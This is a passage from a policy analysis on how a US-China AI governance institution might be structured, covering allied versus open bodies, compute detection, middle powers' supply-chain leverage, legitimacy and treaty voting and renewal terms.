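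The last phase concerns adversaries, and Belfield writes that inviting them in "seems unlikely" because the risk of espionage would be too high. China would have no votes, but the project would show it evidence that the project was not a threat, such as edited risk assessments and test results, and might admit inspectors under an agreement like the START treaties. Belfield argues that a joint project would frighten Beijing less than a purely American one, since a president could not easily persuade several allies to keep a surprise attack secret. But he also expects Washington to make the decisions and only consult its partners, which weakens the reassurance.

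OpenAI briefly proposed something more inclusive. On 13 May 2026, hours before Trump met Xi in Beijing, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the company would support a US-led global body with China as a member. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) quotes his hope to "have countries around the world, including China, potentially participate". Lehane compared the body to the IAEA and suggested building it by linking CAISI with other countries' AI safety institutes. Under this plan, China could join early because the institutes would share tests rather than models. Lehane did not explain who would vote or whether there would be inspections.

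Within weeks, the company's account no longer included China. On 12 June the US government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's two most advanced models over security concerns. Five days later, after a lunch between G7 leaders and AI executives, Lehane described a forum for "the different democratic countries", according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then called for a US-led forum that would make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules", as SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reported. Altman's wording would still allow China to join if it followed the rules, while Lehane's would exclude it.

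OpenAI has a commercial interest in such a forum, since Lehane hoped that common standards would keep frontier models available abroad. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) supports the companies' proposal, provided governments and civil society help set the standards.

According to Semafor, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, likened the forum to the Financial Stability Board, which he once chaired. The board is the best precedent for bringing China in later. The G7 founded its predecessor in 1999 without China, which joined in 2009, after the financial crisis had shown that rich countries could not manage the system alone. It took that long even though the board only makes recommendations, so joining required little of China. Joining an allied AI project would require China to stop competing. Beijing would most likely treat the project as an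 extension of American export controls and try to catch up.

### Starting with everyone

A body open to all states begins with light duties and adds stricter ones as members come to trust it. The UN Secretary-General and many developing countries favour this approach, and both the UN's Global Dialogue and WAICO follow it. Its strength is that states consent to it. At a July discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues, more than one participant saw the Dialogue as the first real chance for governments in the global South to shape AI governance. Others thought the talks were too abstract to produce results.

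The United States could join such a body at any time, but it would probably do so only when the body had something to offer, such as inspections in China. A body that works by consensus would struggle to create those inspections without American help, so its members may continue to agree only on statements and training programmes. The UN climate convention followed a similar course. The United States accepted the general framework, then refused the first protocol with binding limits.

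An open body also depends on governments being free to join it. *US AI take-sides push risks tech split, seen as futile gamble* (Qi and Yin, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times, reports that in August 2026 Reuters saw a draft American letter telling dozens of countries that signing up to China's AI framework would exclude them from the US-led coalition. Fortune's *'Everyone is hedging.'* (2026) describes Kazakhstan, which belongs to both groups, as benefiting from both powers' investments but in a "very precarious spot". Experts quoted in AsiaOne's *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026) think countries may be running out of time to choose freely.

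### Acting in parallel

Sheehan would not build an institution. Under his "AI safety in parallel", the United States and China would only compare methods, and he would share those that help safety much more than capability. If a technique made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable, he would probably want even an adversary to have it.

Sheehan does not expect either side to trust the other's promises. He thinks officials can tell, by questioning their counterparts closely, whether the other side understands a danger and has worked on it. This is useful evidence of competence, but it would not reveal a secret training run. Sheehan treats binding agreements as a bonus and concedes that the approach "might well prove insufficient", in which case both countries would have to adapt quickly.

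This route is the closest to what the two governments are doing now. It could also develop into the early stages that Scher and colleagues describe if the two sides began to check each other's tests instead of only discussing them. Starting with the two powers looks like the most promising way to get both into one institution, because an allied project would give China strong reasons to race and an open body has little to offer Washington. It also gives other countries the least say.

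### Why the two powers need other states

The United States and China hold about 90 per cent of the known large-scale compute, but they would still need other governments to help find small clusters. MIRI's draft treaty requires members to find every cluster larger than sixteen H100 chips. Satellites can spot a data centre with 10,000 of them, but a cluster of 100 would fit in an ordinary building. Scher and colleagues calculate that 100 chips could pass the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in about four months. They also estimate that smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Finding small clusters takes customs officers, tax records and local police, so a government that resents the treaty could undermine it by searching badly, without openly refusing.

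Other governments would have many reasons to resent special terms for the United States and China. Vashistha (2026), in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, complains that the rest of the world has little say in how AI is built, tested and governed. In *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026), columnist Gideon Rachman called the November meeting of Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen "Yalta 2.0", after the 1945 conference at which three leaders decided other countries' futures. He found the Shenzhen meeting chilling even though it produced no significant agreement.

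Other states would also have a grievance over the withdrawal terms in MIRI's draft. A country that leaves must give a year's notice and either hand over its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. South Korea could not withdraw without dismantling its most advanced chip factories. The terms apply equally to the United States and China, but nobody could force either to obey them.

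### What other states could withhold

The obvious candidate is chip equipment, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Dylan's *Challenges to Chokepoints* tested how much power this gives the Netherlands by interviewing former senior American and Dutch officials who had negotiated between 2022 and 2024 over sales to China of ASML's older but still valuable machines.

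The Dutch appeared to do well. The United States restricted its own equipment makers in October 2022, partly to show the Dutch that it would share the cost. The Netherlands did not impose controls until the following June, and licences issued in September let ASML keep shipping for months. China's share of the company's sales rose from 14 per cent in 2022 to 29 per cent in 2023.

The interviews suggest a less flattering explanation. The two governments had agreed the timetable in advance, and Dutch officials revoked licences after the Americans complained about the surge in shipments. Washington could also have claimed authority over ASML's machines from the start, because they contain American technology. Former officials said they held back mainly to protect the alliance, and none mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation.

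Dylan concludes that a middle power has real leverage only if the leading power cannot replace what it would lose, the leading power would suffer more than the country withholding the goods, and that country can survive the response. The Netherlands meets only the first condition, since ASML depends on a light source made in San Diego and a refusal to supply would ruin ASML's own business.

The Dutch case is a single example, and the Dutch had no overwhelming reason to refuse a request to restrict China. A government that feared losing all influence over AGI might accept more harm. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment (2026) consider supply-chain leverage valuable in almost every future, and most valuable if progress is fast and the best models pull far ahead of cheap ones. Washington would then have the strongest reasons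 to restrict foreign access, as it did for a few weeks in June. Both findings can be right, because control of a component may discourage the United States from cutting a country off without being enough to win that country a vote.

Equipment makers have already used much of their leverage over China, because they do not sell it their most advanced machines. They could still stop servicing the older machines or refuse to supply parts.

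Market access may be easier to use as leverage. According to Brookings, public authorities in the European Union spend about 2 trillion euros a year on purchases, equal to 13.6 per cent of the EU's economy. If those authorities bought AI services only from countries that admitted inspectors, American companies would lose customers whose money they need to pay for their data centres. Chinese software would be less affected because anyone can download China's open models for free, but European governments could also exclude Chinese robots and industrial controls.

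Withholding talent is a weaker threat. Forethought suggests that countries could forbid their citizens to work on American AI projects, but many of those people already live in the United States and might prefer to change their citizenship.

### How a coalition could bargain

A coalition would come closer to meeting Dylan's conditions than any one country. The Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea together supply lithography machines, mirrors, wafers and high-bandwidth memory, which neither power could replace quickly. Their weakness is defence, since Japan and South Korea rely on American protection from China and North Korea. Brookings expects Washington to use security ties, chip licences and tariffs against an effort it disliked.

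Brookings therefore advises middle powers not to use these supplies to exert pressure, but to pool money, data and purchasing so that neither power can easily cut them off. Major decisions would need a supermajority, so that no member could dominate the coalition or block its decisions to extract concessions. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) urges Britain to help organise such cooperation, and Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, recommends partnerships built on complementary strengths. But the coalition could not hope to match the frontier, because by Brookings' estimate even a programme focused on industrial AI would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, while five American companies may spend more than $700 billion in 2026 alone.

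A coalition that wants limits on both the United States and China would do better to make them the same offer. Any government that let inspectors count its chips and check its largest training runs would get reliable supplies and access to public contracts. The coalition's members could accept the inspections first, which would make it harder to present the offer as hostile. It would also help if the limits took effect only when both powers had accepted them, so that neither was bound alone.

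The coalition could supply the inspectors too. In 1986 the leaders of Argentina, Greece, India, Mexico, Sweden and Tanzania offered to help monitor a halt to American and Soviet nuclear tests. The Soviet Union was already observing a moratorium, but the United States wanted to continue testing and did not take up the offer. Neutral inspectors can remove the excuse that nobody could check an agreement, but a government may still not want one.

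### Legitimacy and compliance

An institution is *legitimate* to its members if they believe it has the right to make rules, even rules they dislike. In Belfield's own judgement, an allied AI project would be more legitimate than a national or corporate one, but he does not compare the allied project with a body open to China or the global South.

Research gives some reason to think legitimacy affects obedience. In a 2010 experiment by the economists Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman, students played a game in which they could cooperate or exploit each other. A penalty for exploitation increased cooperation more when the players had voted for it than when a computer imposed it. The players were students with equal votes, so the result may not apply to governments or to institutions with unequal votes.

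The UN's sanctions on Libya are a closer case. The Security Council had banned flights there because Libya would not surrender two men accused of bombing an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. In June 1998 the Organisation of African Unity announced that its members would stop enforcing the ban unless the United States and Britain agreed to a trial in a neutral country. That August the two governments accepted a trial in the Netherlands. The African states' threat was only one of the pressures on them. The political scientist Ian Hurd argues that Libya had weakened the sanctions by persuading other governments that they were unfair. Although the United States and Britain were permanent members with vetoes, they still needed other states to carry out the council's decision.

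There is less evidence on weighted voting itself. The survey of voting structures discussed earlier links it to lower compliance, but institutions with weighted votes also differ from others in what they require of their members. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom warned in 1996 that states often comply with treaties because the treaties require them to change very little. An AI agreement with equal votes and trivial duties could have a perfect compliance record. The findings support giving other states a real part in decisions, but they do not show that every state needs an equal vote.

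### Terms the rest might accept

The simplest compromise is a two-power council alongside an assembly elected by the other members. The assembly could decide matters that mainly affect those members, including how to share benefits, when inspectors may refuse a training run in a third country, and whether an attack on a suspected site there was justified. Washington and Beijing would give up little control over their own AI under this arrangement, whereas an assembly that could overrule the council on training limits would probably drive them both away. They would still worry that the assembly might protect a secret project, so inspections should go ahead while it debates.

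The assembly could also make vetoes more embarrassing. Since April 2022, the UN General Assembly has met to debate every veto cast by a permanent member of the Security Council. This has not stopped Russia or the United States from using the veto, but a similar rule would at least make a power that blocked an inspection explain itself to the states whose police it relied on.

Reserved seats could expire after, say, ten years. If an election automatically followed, either power might leave before its seat expired. If the old terms continued until both powers agreed to change them, either could keep its seat indefinitely by refusing. As a compromise, each power could keep its seat for another term if inspectors confirmed that it had met its obligations. A seat would then depend on conduct as well as strength, though the inspectors would face great pressure to confirm compliance.

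MIRI's draft provides for a conference of all members every three years, but the two-member council convenes it, and only the council can amend the treaty. The NPT shows that such reviews may achieve little. Its non-nuclear members had leverage in 1995, when the treaty's initial 25-year term was ending, but they agreed to extend it indefinitely in return for promises on disarmament. Three review conferences in a row have since failed. An AI treaty should therefore require repeated renewal, and members should not be able to give up that requirement in a single vote.

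The whole agreement could collapse on the date chosen for renewal. To reduce that risk, the limits on dangerous training could be permanent, with only the voting rules and the two powers' privileges coming up for renewal. The United States and China would dislike this, but they could still protect themselves with a veto over new limits.

Most states without frontier developers would probably accept such terms if the benefits were real, since they have little influence now and the strictest limits would fall on others. South Korea, Japan and the larger European countries would be harder to satisfy because they have developers to protect and goods that the United States and China both need. They would want a vote on the limits. If the two powers refused, these countries might still sign, but the two powers would then be relying on reluctant governments to search for hidden chips.
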